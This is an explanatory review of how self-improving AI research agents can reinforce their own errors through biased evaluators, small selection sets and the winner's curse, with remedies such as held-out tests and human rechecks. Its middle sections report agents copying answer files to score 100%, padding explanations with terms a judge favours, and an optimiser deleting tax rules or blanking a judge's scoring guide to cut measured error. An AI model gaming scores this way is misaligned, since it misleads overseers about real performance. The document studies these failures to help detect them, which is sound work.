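# How self-improving research agents can reinforce their own errors, and what can correct them

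## How a research agent learns from its own experiments

A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and interprets experiments with little or no human help. Most consist of a large language model, which writes text and computer code, inside a program that lets the model search the literature, run its code and read the output. A self-improving research agent also uses its results to change how it does later research. It might keep notes on ideas that failed, rewrite its own instructions or add a tool that checks its arithmetic. Designers build such systems because an agent without a memory repeats its mistakes, and can use a day of computing on an approach that failed the week before. But if the agent stores a wrong conclusion, the error affects its later experiments too.

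Most work on AI systems that take part in their own improvement is very recent. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collected 1,250 papers on such systems from 2024 to 2026, and 74% of them had appeared in 2026. Part of the search favoured new papers, so the true growth is probably less steep. Only 139 concern automated research. The others mostly deal with how models revise their answers, train on their own output or grade each other.

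### The self-improvement loop

All these systems run some version of a self-improvement loop: the agent acts, something scores the outcome, and the agent changes its own methods accordingly. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write one turn of the loop as

$$\Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \tau_j, r_j).$$

Here $\Pi_j$ is the whole agent at task $j$. Its trajectory $\tau_j$ is the stored record of what it did and observed during that task, and $r_j$ is the feedback it received, which can be a number or a written comment. The function $f$ is the update procedure, which outputs the agent for the next task. Gao and colleagues require that the change persist, so an agent that corrects a draft twice but keeps nothing from the exercise has not improved itself.

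The feedback comes from an evaluator, which may be a test set, a program, a language model or a person. Chen and colleagues distinguish verifiers, such as proof checkers, which guarantee that whatever passes is correct, from judges, which offer no such guarantee. This literature defines improvement only relative to an evaluator, so an agent has improved when its scores have gone up.

When an agent's changes are evaluated on test items, the selection set contains the items whose scores decide which change the agent keeps, and the held-out set contains items that play no part in choosing or shaping any change. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions, kept a rewrite if it scored better on a selection set of as few as 16 items, and measured the outcome on 600 held-out items. The overstatement is the gain on the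 selection set minus the gain on the held-out set. It tends to be positive because a change can score well on a small test through luck as well as merit.

An agent often keeps a stored lesson from a trajectory, which is a rule, summary or skill that it infers from the record and saves for later use. *ReasoningBank* (2025) describes such a memory for agents that operate websites. Early lessons are simple procedures, such as finding the navigation links, and with experience they develop into routines for checking. The system draws lessons from both successful and failed trajectories, and a language model classifies each trajectory as a success or a failure.

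### What changes and what stays fixed

An update could alter several parts of an agent. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *RecurSciBench*, an independent test of four self-improving research systems, distinguish five:

| Part | What it contains | Systems that revise it |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions | Answers and code for a single task | All four |
| Memory | Stored experience | EvoScientist, HyperAgents, InternAgent-1.5 |
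| Harness | Instructions, tools, reusable workflows | EvoScientist, SIA-H, HyperAgents |
| Improvement strategy | The procedure that produces the updates | HyperAgents |
| Model weights | The numbers a model acquires in training | None in this test |

Because the weights stay fixed, these agents store what they learn in text and code that a person can read. The evaluator usually stays fixed too. Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed external evaluator "bounded". They call improvement "open-ended" when the system also rewrites its own criteria or the process it uses to improve. Nearly all of the papers they collected describe bounded improvement.

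An agent can still change a great deal within that limit. In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that revises its own search rules, diagnostic tools, memory and control flow between batches of experiments, while the task's evaluator and the budget of attempts stay the same. On one programming-contest problem, the agent found that a rule for discarding weak candidates was reversed and had kept the five worst. Fixing the rule brought back a candidate that the final winner descended from.

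### EvoScientist, step by step

*EvoScientist* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026), from a group based mainly at Huawei, runs the loop across a whole research project using three agents. A researcher agent proposes ideas, an engineer agent writes and runs the code, and an evolution manager turns the record of both into lessons. The lessons go into two memories, one for good and bad research directions and one for ways of handling data and training models.

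A run begins with a user's goal, such as a proposal on speech recognition for languages with little recorded data. The researcher agent looks up the two entries in the ideas memory that most resemble the goal, reads the relevant papers and drafts ideas. It reviews each draft and uses the review to write refined versions, up to 21 candidates in all. The agent then runs a tournament, comparing candidates in pairs for novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity. It ranks them by Elo rating, a system used in chess that gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. The evolution manager writes up the top three as "promising directions" for the memory. Only the first becomes a full proposal and is tested in an experiment, so the second and third enter the memory as promising based only on their ranking.

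The engineer agent retrieves the most similar entry from its own memory and works in four stages. It writes a first implementation (at most 20 attempts), tunes the settings (at most 12), implements the proposed method (at most 12), and runs ablations (at most 18), in which it removes parts of the method to see what each contributes. When code crashes, the agent reads the error log, revises the code and tries again. At each stage it keeps the version that performs best.

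A proposal counts as failed if the engineer finds no working code within the budget. If the experiments ran, a language model reads the report and judges whether the method did worse than the baseline, the existing method it should beat. The manager's prompt lists three labels: NoExecutableWithinBudget, WorseThanBaseline and, for everything else, ValidatedOrInconclusive. The last label therefore covers both methods that beat the baseline and inconclusive experiments. For a failure, the manager writes a memory entry with a summary, the conditions that trigger the problem and "Do-not-repeat notes". The researcher agent can retrieve this entry when a similar goal comes up. The manager also draws strategies from the code and its history and adds them to the engineer's memory.

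Language models therefore make most of the judgements. They review the ideas, decide the matches, describe the promising directions, compare the results with the baseline and infer why something failed. The fixed rules are few: three ideas go into memory, one is tested, each stage has a limit on attempts, and a proposal without working code counts as a failure. The manager receives even this last rule as an instruction in its prompt, though it leaves little to interpret, because whether a program runs is a matter of fact. But the agent can still record a sound direction as a dead end because it failed to write the code.

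### Evidence that the memory helps

Lyu and colleagues compared EvoScientist's ideas with those of seven other systems on 30 research questions. The language model Gemini-3-flash judged each pair of ideas twice, with the order swapped. Averaged over the four qualities, EvoScientist's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by between 29 percentage points (against AI Scientist-v2) and 93 (against Virtual Scientist). Three annotators with doctorates in relevant fields also preferred EvoScientist's ideas to those of four of the stronger systems, by 34 to 84 points.

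Removing parts of the learning gave more telling results. Without the entries on failed proposals, the system's ideas lost to those of the full version on feasibility in 63% of comparisons and won in 10%. With neither promising nor failed directions in memory, they lost in 83%. These figures are the best support for keeping a record of failures, but the judge was instructed to score feasibility by the rigour of the research design, and expressly not by which idea is more likely to succeed. So proposals that draw on past failures read as better planned, but only experiments could show whether they work more often.

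In the experiments, stored lessons mostly helped the engineer agent with the more routine parts of its work. With these lessons, the share of its code that ran and produced valid output rose from 34.39% to 44.56%, averaged over the four stages. At the third stage, where the agent implements its new idea, the share rose only from 20.33% to 21.57%.

Lyu and colleagues also had the system write six complete papers and submitted them to the AI Scientist track of ICAIS 2025, a conference on automated research. The track accepted 26 of 82 submissions, including all six from the system, one of which won the best paper award. This is a strong result for the system as a whole, but it is little evidence of how much the memory helped, because no version without a memory competed.

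Two outside groups have since tested EvoScientist on problems with definite scores, and they disagree about the size of the benefit. Xu and colleagues let a later release, which also writes reusable skills for itself, learn from one set of tasks, then froze it and ran it on 20 new ones. They did this with six different sets of learning material. The average gain ranged from 0.39% to 2.24%, but each time between 9 and 12 of the 20 tasks came out worse than before. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceClaw*, found larger gains. Across 23 disciplines, EvoScientist beat an agent that could not learn by an average of 10.55% on new datasets, and its success rate rose from 77.72% to 86.35% over seven rounds. Their own system did better still. The feedback available during learning may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues provided separate validation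 tasks for vetting changes, and EvoScientist kept 56 of 161 candidate changes. In Xu and colleagues' test, it received no scores against the true answers while it was learning. But the models and tasks also differed, and Zhang and colleagues say that broader claims need repeated runs.

One lesson EvoScientist learned in Xu and colleagues' test helps explain why the benefit is so patchy. The agent learned to write a separate program that recomputes its numbers before it submits them, and did so in 38 of 60 test runs, compared with 2 of 60 before learning. On a task about crack growth, the check exposed a bug that had made the predictions constant within each specimen, and the corrected run beat all three runs of the original agent. On a task about infrared spectra, the agent verified its predictions in all three runs, but all three scored below the original agent because the calculations were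 correct for a poorly chosen model.

### Random and systematic error

Repeating an experiment can also leave some errors undetected. The JCGM, the international committee responsible for the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements. Metrologists generally assume that random error averages out to zero over many repeats. Systematic error shifts the result in the same direction each time, so averaging does not remove it.

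Suppose an agent tests a new data-cleaning step that has no real effect on accuracy. The step drops incomplete records from the test data, and because these happen to be the hardest to predict, dropping them adds 3 percentage points to every score. Each experiment also has random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. A single experiment will show a gain of 3 points, give or take 5, which is weak evidence of an improvement. Averaging $n$ experiments reduces the standard error to $5/\sqrt{n}$ but leaves the 3-point bias unchanged. After 25 experiments the standard error is 1 point. After 100 it is half a point, and the average is about six standard errors from the true effect of zero.

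These 100 experiments make a false finding look nearly certain. With only random error, their results would have converged on zero. Testing on a held-out set won't reveal the problem if the agent cleans that set the same way. The test has to include the incomplete records.

### From a high score to valid knowledge

A score can thus be high and perfectly repeatable without supporting the claim drawn from it. To support the claim, the score has to measure what the claim is about, which researchers call construct validity. The result also has to depend on the evidence, hold on cases not used to find it, and hold up when repeated by a process that does not share the original's likely faults.

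Agents often fail to meet that last condition. Zhang (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents built on Claude models questions about single-cell biology with the relevant data, and they answered 95% correctly. Without any data they still answered 83% correctly, which an agent can do from prior knowledge or by ruling out the other options. Zhang then credited a correct answer only if the agent also reacted when the data were missing and followed the data when they pointed the other way. By that standard, the score was 41%. On ten tasks, hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed reversed data from 58% to 93%, which suggests that the models' prior knowledge was competing with the data.

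*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that research agents routinely ignore evidence they have gathered. In an agent that learns from its own results, this does more harm than an inflated benchmark score. When such an agent writes a lesson into its memory, the lesson may record only what the model believed before the experiment, and the agent would then mistake it for an experimental finding in its next project.

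## The argument that self-improvement can reinforce bias

One false lesson in memory need not do lasting harm, since later experiments may contradict it. The worry about self-improving agents is that later experiments often won't, and that the agent will meanwhile come to rely on the lesson more. The argument has four premises:

1. *Feedback.* Past results decide which methods and experiments the agent uses next.
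2. *Systematic error.* The results, or the evaluator that scores them, err in a consistent direction.
3. *Concealment.* The evidence that the agent gathers next does not expose the error.
4. *Selection.* The agent more often keeps the strategies that benefit from the error.

If all four hold, the error persists or spreads while the agent's recorded success rises. This is bias reinforcement, in which a systematic error makes the agent more likely to reuse the strategies that benefit from it. It can happen even if the agent is careful and honest at every step.

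### Two methods and a lenient evaluator

Suppose an agent has two methods of analysing data. Method A truly succeeds 45% of the time and method B 50%. The evaluator scores B correctly but credits A with 60%, perhaps because A produces tidier reports. The agent starts by using each method for half its projects, and after every round it adjusts their shares in proportion to measured success. If $p_t$ is A's share in round $t$, then

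$$p_{t+1} = \frac{0.60\,p_t}{0.60\,p_t + 0.50\,(1-p_t)}.$$

The odds of A against B therefore grow by a factor of 0.60/0.50 = 1.2 each round. After ten rounds they are $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2 to 1.

| Rounds completed | Share of A | Measured success | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 71% | 57.1% | 46.4% |
| 10 | 86% | 58.6% | 45.7% |
| 20 | 97% | 59.7% | 45.1% |

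With an accurate evaluator, A's share would have fallen to 26% after ten rounds and true success would have risen to 48.7%.

Whether the evaluator leads the agent to the worse strategy depends on how much more it overrates one strategy than the other. Here it overrates A by 15 points relative to B, which is more than B's real lead of 5 points. If it had overrated A by only 4 points, B would still have won, though more slowly. If it had overrated both methods by 15 points, every score would have been wrong, but the agent would still have moved towards B.

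### How strongly past results steer an agent

The feedback premise is close to true by definition, because an agent whose results never changed its later work would not be self-improving. The influence may still be too weak to matter. EvoScientist's stored lessons barely raised its average score in Xu and colleagues' test, which might suggest that such lessons can do little harm, but the small average concealed larger effects in both directions. A weak influence would also only slow the process down. If the agent in the example responded to scores a tenth as strongly, so that the odds grew by a factor of $1.2^{0.1}$ a round, A would reach 55% after ten rounds and 86% after a hundred.

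Designers can also limit what passes from one round to the next. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that improves a 30-billion-parameter language model by running its further training without human help. In each round, eight agents start from the same human-checked code, with no memory of earlier rounds, and a winning recipe never replaces that code. The group chose this design after an earlier version failed. In that version, specialised agents built on one another's half-finished work, and unnoticed changes piled up along with the intended ones. Past results still steer the search in the stricter design, because another agent rewrites the search policy between rounds, and that policy includes a growing list headed "Don't waste budget on".

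### Evaluators that lean one way

Language models used as judges seem to favour some kinds of work, rather than only making random mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running loops in which one language model rewrote the instructions of another, mostly for reviewing contracts. In a smaller set of tests on code quality, the judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that would run out of memory and crash under sustained load. A human expert gave it 1. The judge also praised a program's error handling as defensive when the program silently discarded every error. It had noticed the relevant code but mistaken a fault for a strength, so asking it to pay closer attention would not have helped.

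Bias gets worse when the same model does the work and grades it, because the same preferences shape both. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) reviews evidence that language models prefer text like their own, and that the preference is stronger in models that are better at recognising their own writing. Agents also can't reliably build fairer evaluators for themselves. *EvalResearchBench* (2026) had agents design evaluators that should reproduce the scores of established benchmarks. The agents fixed many faults during pilot runs, but their final evaluators could still cut answers short, which consistently penalises long answers, or let a few heavily weighted questions dominate the score.

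### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics offers the best counterexample. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language whose core program, the kernel, checks every step. A sound checker never accepts a proof of a false theorem, so an agent cannot benefit from that kind of error. Chen and colleagues therefore rank formal verifiers above all other evaluators, including software tests, learned judges and a model's own confidence. A team of Claude agents at Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and checked one another's, while people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. With that line fixed, a badly worded intermediate statement could waste the agents' time but could not make a sound checker accept a false theorem.

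However, the kernel checks only the formal statement, which may not match what the mathematician meant. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants. Their software raised 4,833 warnings and could mechanically certify the defect in 398 of them, for instance by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. An early version of one problem had contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows, so a trivial proof passed. In other problems, Lean's convention that 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers silently changed the question.

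These defects lowered some scores and raised others, because a misstatement can make a problem either impossible or easy. But of the misstated problems, an agent that stores whatever it can prove will keep only the easy ones. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One is correct, one is false for the empty set, and one is trivially true and unrelated to the theorem. A prover would fail on the false version and prove the other two, but the proofs wouldn't show which of those two was correct. The agent could then cite the trivial version in later proofs as if it were the real theorem.

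Translating a proof into Lean can also bias the check towards approval. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to check them. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, that would have stopped the Lean version from compiling. The software corrected the slip, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong. A research agent that checked its own draft this way could end up verifying a corrected step instead of the one it wrote.

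Even with a perfect proof checker and perfectly stated theorems, an agent still has to choose which topics to work on. Suppose it divides its time between branches of mathematics according to how many theorems it has proved in each. It will soon spend most of its time on a branch with many easy theorems, and the other branches will look unproductive because it hardly works on them. Every theorem it has proved is true, but the agent is wrong to treat the number of theorems as a measure of how interesting a branch is. Chen and colleagues report that systems that set their own training problems narrow in a similar way, converging on the small range of problems that earns the reward.

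### Why more evidence may not expose the error

There is a classic reply to worries about concealment: given enough evidence, initial errors wash out. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known version in 1962, and QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives an accessible proof. Let $T$ be the true probability distribution over endless sequences of observations and $L$ the learner's. Suppose that $L$ gives some positive probability to every event that has positive probability under $T$, a condition called absolute continuity. If the learner updates by Bayes' rule, then with probability one under $T$,

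$$\sup_A \bigl|\,L(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - T(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\,\bigr| \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty,$$

where $A$ ranges over all events in the future sequence. The learner's forecasts thus end up as good as those of someone who knew the true distribution. QuantEcon illustrates the idea with two forecasters who start out expecting a coin to land heads 11% and 89% of the time. The coin's real rate is 65%, and after 600 flips their forecasts differ by about one percentage point. (For a coin with one fixed rate, the convergence strictly follows from a related result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.)

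The conditions are demanding because the learner needs unlimited data, must update correctly, and must not have ruled out the truth in advance. Research agents, by contrast, often ignore evidence they already have. According to a converse theorem in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the requirement not to rule out the truth is nearly unavoidable for convergence this strong.

But suppose an agent meets every condition. The theorem concerns forecasts of observations, and what the agent in the two-method example observes is scores. It will learn to forecast that A scores 60%, which is exactly right. Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that A works 60% of the time and the evaluator is fair, and $H_2$ the hypothesis that A works 45% of the time and the evaluator passes some of its failures. Both give the same probability to any record of scores $s$, so by Bayes' rule

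$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid s)}{P(H_2 \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid H_1)}{P(s \mid H_2)} \cdot \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

A million more scores would not change the agent's confidence in its evaluator, but having a person recheck a few results could quickly show whether that confidence is justified. If the evaluator's only fault is that it passes failures, a quarter of A's recorded successes are false, and a person who rechecked ten of them at random would have a 94% chance of finding at least one false success.

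An agent that chooses its own experiments has a further problem, because it learns only about what it tries. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that this problem can arise for AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. They give it a "dogmatic prior", under which it strongly suspects that departing from a certain policy will bring zero reward forever. While it follows the policy, the punishing environment and the ordinary ones produce identical observations. The suspicion therefore never weakens, even though all the agent's forecasts about that policy can be accurate. With rewards between 0 and 1, one version of this prior puts the probability of punishment at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, so the agent values any departure at no more than $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.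 For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent is 91% sure of punishment and sticks to the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than a tenth of the maximum reward.

This prior is contrived, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that more exploration reduces the problem. One way to explore is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Exploration supplies missing data, but it does not help an agent that misinterprets its data.

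*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) describes an instructor who misreads the effect of her own feedback. She watches a student perform, praises or criticises the performance, and then watches the student perform again. The two performances are independent, and her comment has no effect. But she doesn't realise that an unusually good or bad performance tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, so she attributes any change to her comment. If she praises above-average performances and criticises the rest, the next performance is on average 0.8 standard deviations worse after praise and 0.8 better after criticism. Criticism seems to work, so she starts criticising some good performances too, although she dislikes giving undeserved criticism, especially for better performances. By the time she criticises everything up to one standard deviation above average, which is 84% of performances,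 the apparent advantage of criticism has grown from 1.6 to 1.8 standard deviations. Her own choices have made the false belief look better supported, even though she keeps using both praise and criticism. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) cites a similar case, in which an overconfident agent's actions produce data that strengthen its mistaken beliefs.

An agent can stop reinforcing its bias if it also has an outside measure and a reason to trust it. The training system of Shi and colleagues scored models on an internal test and also submitted them to a public competition. In later rounds, some candidates raised the internal score to a record 0.93–0.94, mostly by improving on equation puzzles, where accuracy rose from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The competition score stayed at 0.84–0.85. The system then began to look for changes that might lower the internal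 score while raising the external one. It finished at 0.86, one point behind the best human entry. The correction is impressive, but people had written the rule that the competition score outranks the internal one. The agent also consulted the competition score after every round, so it was not a held-out test of the final model.

### How the errors get selected

Selection does harm only if the agent finds a strategy that benefits from the evaluator's error. The loops that Wahi ran found such strategies within a few rounds, although an agent searching a large space of strategies might never find one. In one loop, an optimiser rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and kept the version whose ratings were closest to the reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the surrounding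 software recorded each missing rating as a 3. Since a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop therefore promoted the empty instructions, and a person caught the mistake.

In another case, a software bug labelled a contract compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the evaluator marked its answer wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions to remove this "error". An optimiser could delete a safety check in the same way if the check lowers an agent's score.

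All four premises held in these examples, at least until someone intervened. The examples come from one engineer's field report, and most of the test suites had fewer than 50 cases. The loops revised instructions for reviewing documents and code, where a run lasts about five rounds and each round gives a clear score. These examples show that the process occurs in working systems, but not how often it would occur in open-ended research, where feedback is slower and the agent has more ways to go wrong.

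### Telling bias reinforcement from similar problems

Chance can also lead an agent to adopt bad methods. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) notes that testing over many rounds raises the probability that at least one test errs. If each of 20 useless changes has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates the gain further (the winner's curse). More data of the same kind will expose a chance error but not a systematic one. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that discards stored skills when a judge finds that they fail. If the judge passes too many failures, extra samples no longer help the system find the bad skills. A chance error can also become systematic. If a method does badly in its first trial through bad luck and the agent never tries it again, that error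 biases every later decision in the same direction.

In reward hacking, an agent raises its score without doing the task. Some of Wahi's agents found files with the expected answers and copied them. One scored 100% on a contract suite this way, compared with 68.1% without access to the files. Reward hacking can happen in a single run, without any learning. Bias reinforcement can happen even when an agent does all its work honestly, like the one that drifts towards method A. A single change can involve both. One optimiser found that the judge gave higher scores to explanations with certain legal terms, and had the agent put them in every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. Padding the explanations was reward hacking, and it was also bias reinforcement because the loop kept the padding in response to the judge's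 consistent bias towards those terms.

Chen and colleagues describe model collapse, in which models that train on their own output lose the rarer kinds of output and then degenerate. This can happen without an evaluator, but not to an agent whose weights stay fixed. If an agent trains on the reports of its own that an evaluator rated highest, model collapse is hard to distinguish from bias reinforcement. The reports may grow more alike because the agent trains on its own output or because the evaluator rates one style more highly. Training a copy of the agent on a random sample of the reports would help to tell the two apart. If the copy loses variety just as fast, the evaluator's ratings are not the main cause.

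Finally, an agent that uses method A for 86% of its projects may be right to do so if the method is better for that work, but the agent's own scores look much the same whether or not it is. Outside observers can also find this hard to judge. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that agents settled on their first approach too quickly in tasks that called for creativity, but cautions that the researchers' own expectations may have influenced that judgement. The system of Shi and colleagues is even harder to judge because its specialisation began as a good decision. In the early rounds, working on whichever type of puzzle looked weakest improved the model. Later, the same policy raised only the internal score, and without the competition results the agent would have had no reason to stop.

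## Keeping whatever scores better on a small test

An agent that tries several changes and keeps whichever scores best will tend to record more progress than it has made, even if its evaluator is unbiased. The change with the highest score has usually benefited more from luck than the others, so its measured gain is too high on average. This effect, known as the winner's curse, turns random measurement error into systematic error.

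Most self-improving systems choose their changes by greedy acceptance. The agent scores a new version of itself on a small selection set and keeps it if it beats the current version. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares such an agent to a scientist who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and believes every statistically significant result.

### How much the winner is overrated

Hu and Tang model a single round in which an agent writes $K$ candidates and scores them on $n$ items. The measured gain of candidate $k$ is its share of correct answers minus the incumbent's share on the same items:

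$$\hat\Delta_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[r_k(x_i) - r_0(x_i)\bigr].$$

Here $r_k(x_i)$ is 1 if candidate $k$ answers item $x_i$ correctly and 0 if not, and $r_0$ is the same for the incumbent. The true gain is what the candidate would achieve on an unlimited supply of similar items. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true gains across candidates, and $e$ that of the noise specific to each candidate. If both follow normal distributions, the measured gains of one round's candidates vary around their average with variance $\sigma^2 = s^2 + e^2$. The share of this variance that comes from real differences is the reliability,

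$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}.$$

The best-scoring candidate leads the average candidate by $\sigma\kappa$ in measured gain, where $\kappa$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws (about 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16). Only a fraction $h^2$ of that lead is real, so the expected overstatement is

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa.$$

Animal breeders use the same reasoning to predict how much of the advantage of selected parents will reappear in their offspring.

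Suppose an agent compares 4 candidates whose true gains have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the candidate-specific noise has a variance of 0.05 per item, so $e = \sqrt{0.05/n}$.

| Items | Noise $e$ (points) | Reliability $h^2$ | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 | 0.22 | 6.53 | 1.46 | 5.07 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 0.54 | 4.22 | 2.26 | 1.96 |
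| 256 | 1.4 | 0.82 | 3.41 | 2.80 | 0.61 |

With 16 test items, the error can make a harmful rewrite look like an improvement. If the average rewrite lowers accuracy by 2 points, the winner will on average look 4.5 points better than the incumbent but actually be half a point worse. With 256 items, it will look 1.4 points better and actually be 0.8 points better. Harmful rewrites are common in practice. When Hu and Tang scored every candidate on 600 held-out items, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the incumbent.

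The agent then selects for luck a second time, because it accepts a change only if the measured gain is positive. A single candidate that actually lowers accuracy by $e$ has a 16% chance of passing, and when it passes, its score is too high by $1.53e$ on average. In the 16-item example, ignoring any error in the incumbent's own score, the agent would then record an average gain of about 3 points for a change that lowers accuracy by 5.6 points.

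The formula fits real rewrites fairly well. Hu and Tang compared the winner's true lead with its measured lead in nine settings, and the formula's prediction of the ratio was off by 0.064 on average. With 16 test items, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead was real. Assuming a normal distribution makes scores look too reliable when a few rewrites fail catastrophically. Using the actual distribution of effects cut the average error to 0.034.

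### The pre-registered study

Hu and Tang then fixed five hypotheses in writing and ran complete loops. Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four rewrites per round. The tasks were to sort questions into 50 types (TREC), sort bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solve school arithmetic problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang ran each setting eight times for every combination of acceptance rule and test size. They drew the examples of failure shown to the models from a separate pool, so that a larger test would improve only the evaluation of the rewrites and not the examples that guided them.

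The table gives the results for greedy acceptance. The gap is the final score on the selection set minus held-out accuracy. It differs slightly from the overstatement because the starting instruction's score on 16 items can also be high or low by chance.

| Setting | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Gap, 16 items | Gap, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B model | +13.7 | +24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
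| TREC, 7B model | +14.0 | +20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B model | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B model | +1.5 | +3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

As predicted, the gap shrank with larger selection sets, from 13 to 20 points with 16 items to 1 to 5 points with 256. The fall was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058). The other hypotheses had less support. Larger selection sets produced better instructions on TREC but not detectably on GSM8K. Earlier trial runs had suggested that small-test loops would damage performance on Banking77, but this time performance ended about where it started, while scores on the selection set rose by 12.5 points. Two hypotheses predicted that stricter acceptance rules would beat greedy acceptance, and both failed.

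The models in this study are old and small, but a newer one had the same problem. Qwen3.5-4B started from a competent instruction, so the easy first improvement was no longer available. With 16 items, its loops recorded average gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 items, the recorded gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after seeing the first half's results, so they call the combined significance tests exploratory.

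They also examined two existing prompt optimizers, programs that search for better instructions. GEPA revises instructions in the light of their failures and returns the one with the best validation score. After 1,000 evaluations with 16 validation items, its scores implied a gain of 38.8 points on TREC when the real gain was 19.2, and 18.8 points on Banking77 when the real gain was 1.2. On GSM8K they implied a gain of 6.2 points for a program that was 0.9 points worse. With 256 items, the implied and real gains differed by at most 3 points. (GEPA's developers report their published results on separate test sets, so this does not undermine them.)

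However, a larger validation set did not make GEPA's instructions better. With a budget of 2,250 evaluations, the real gain on TREC was 18.5 points with 16 items and 19.0 with 256, probably because the smaller set left more evaluations for search. GEPA collected 91 programs with the small set and 9 with the large one. MIPROv2, the other optimizer, chooses from a fixed list of proposed instructions, so a small test did not give it more instructions to try. Its real gain on TREC was 5.8 points with 16 items and 11.4 with 256. A small test therefore distorts the recorded gains more consistently than it reduces the real gains.

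### Lock-in by a lucky incumbent

Most loops reuse the same selection set every round, so a chance error becomes systematic for the rest of the run. If an instruction scores well by chance on 16 particular items, scoring it again on those items gives the same inflated result. In Hu and Tang's greedy loops with 16 items, the incumbent's score was 7.6 points too high in the first three rounds and 13.6 points too high in rounds 11 to 20, after adjusting for luck in the starting instruction's score.

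An inflated score could protect the incumbent. The error in a measured gain is the candidate's error minus the incumbent's, so overestimating the incumbent lowers every later measured gain. If the incumbent's score is 10 points too high, a rewrite that is truly 5 points better will, with average luck, appear 5 points worse, and the agent will reject it. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. It would make the agent lose a good idea, which is the opposite error from the winner's curse.

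Several of their observations fit this account. In the first round, when the starting instruction was still in place, scores on 16 items overstated the gains from accepted changes by 9.1 points, close to the 9.0 the model predicted. Later changes were compared with an incumbent that had won on the same items, and their gains were overstated by only 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 that a fresh test would imply. In separate runs with 256 items, the share of candidates that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20, while the share that beat it on held-out items fell only from 50% to 16%.

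But Hu and Tang do not claim to have isolated the mechanism. Most of the late candidates that looked better on held-out items were ahead by less than 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error. The share that were ahead by more than that fell from 32% to 2.3%, about as fast as the share that passed the test. The loop may have been producing fewer good candidates. Later candidates are also rewrites of the incumbent, so their scores may share some of its chance error, which would partly cancel when the two are compared.

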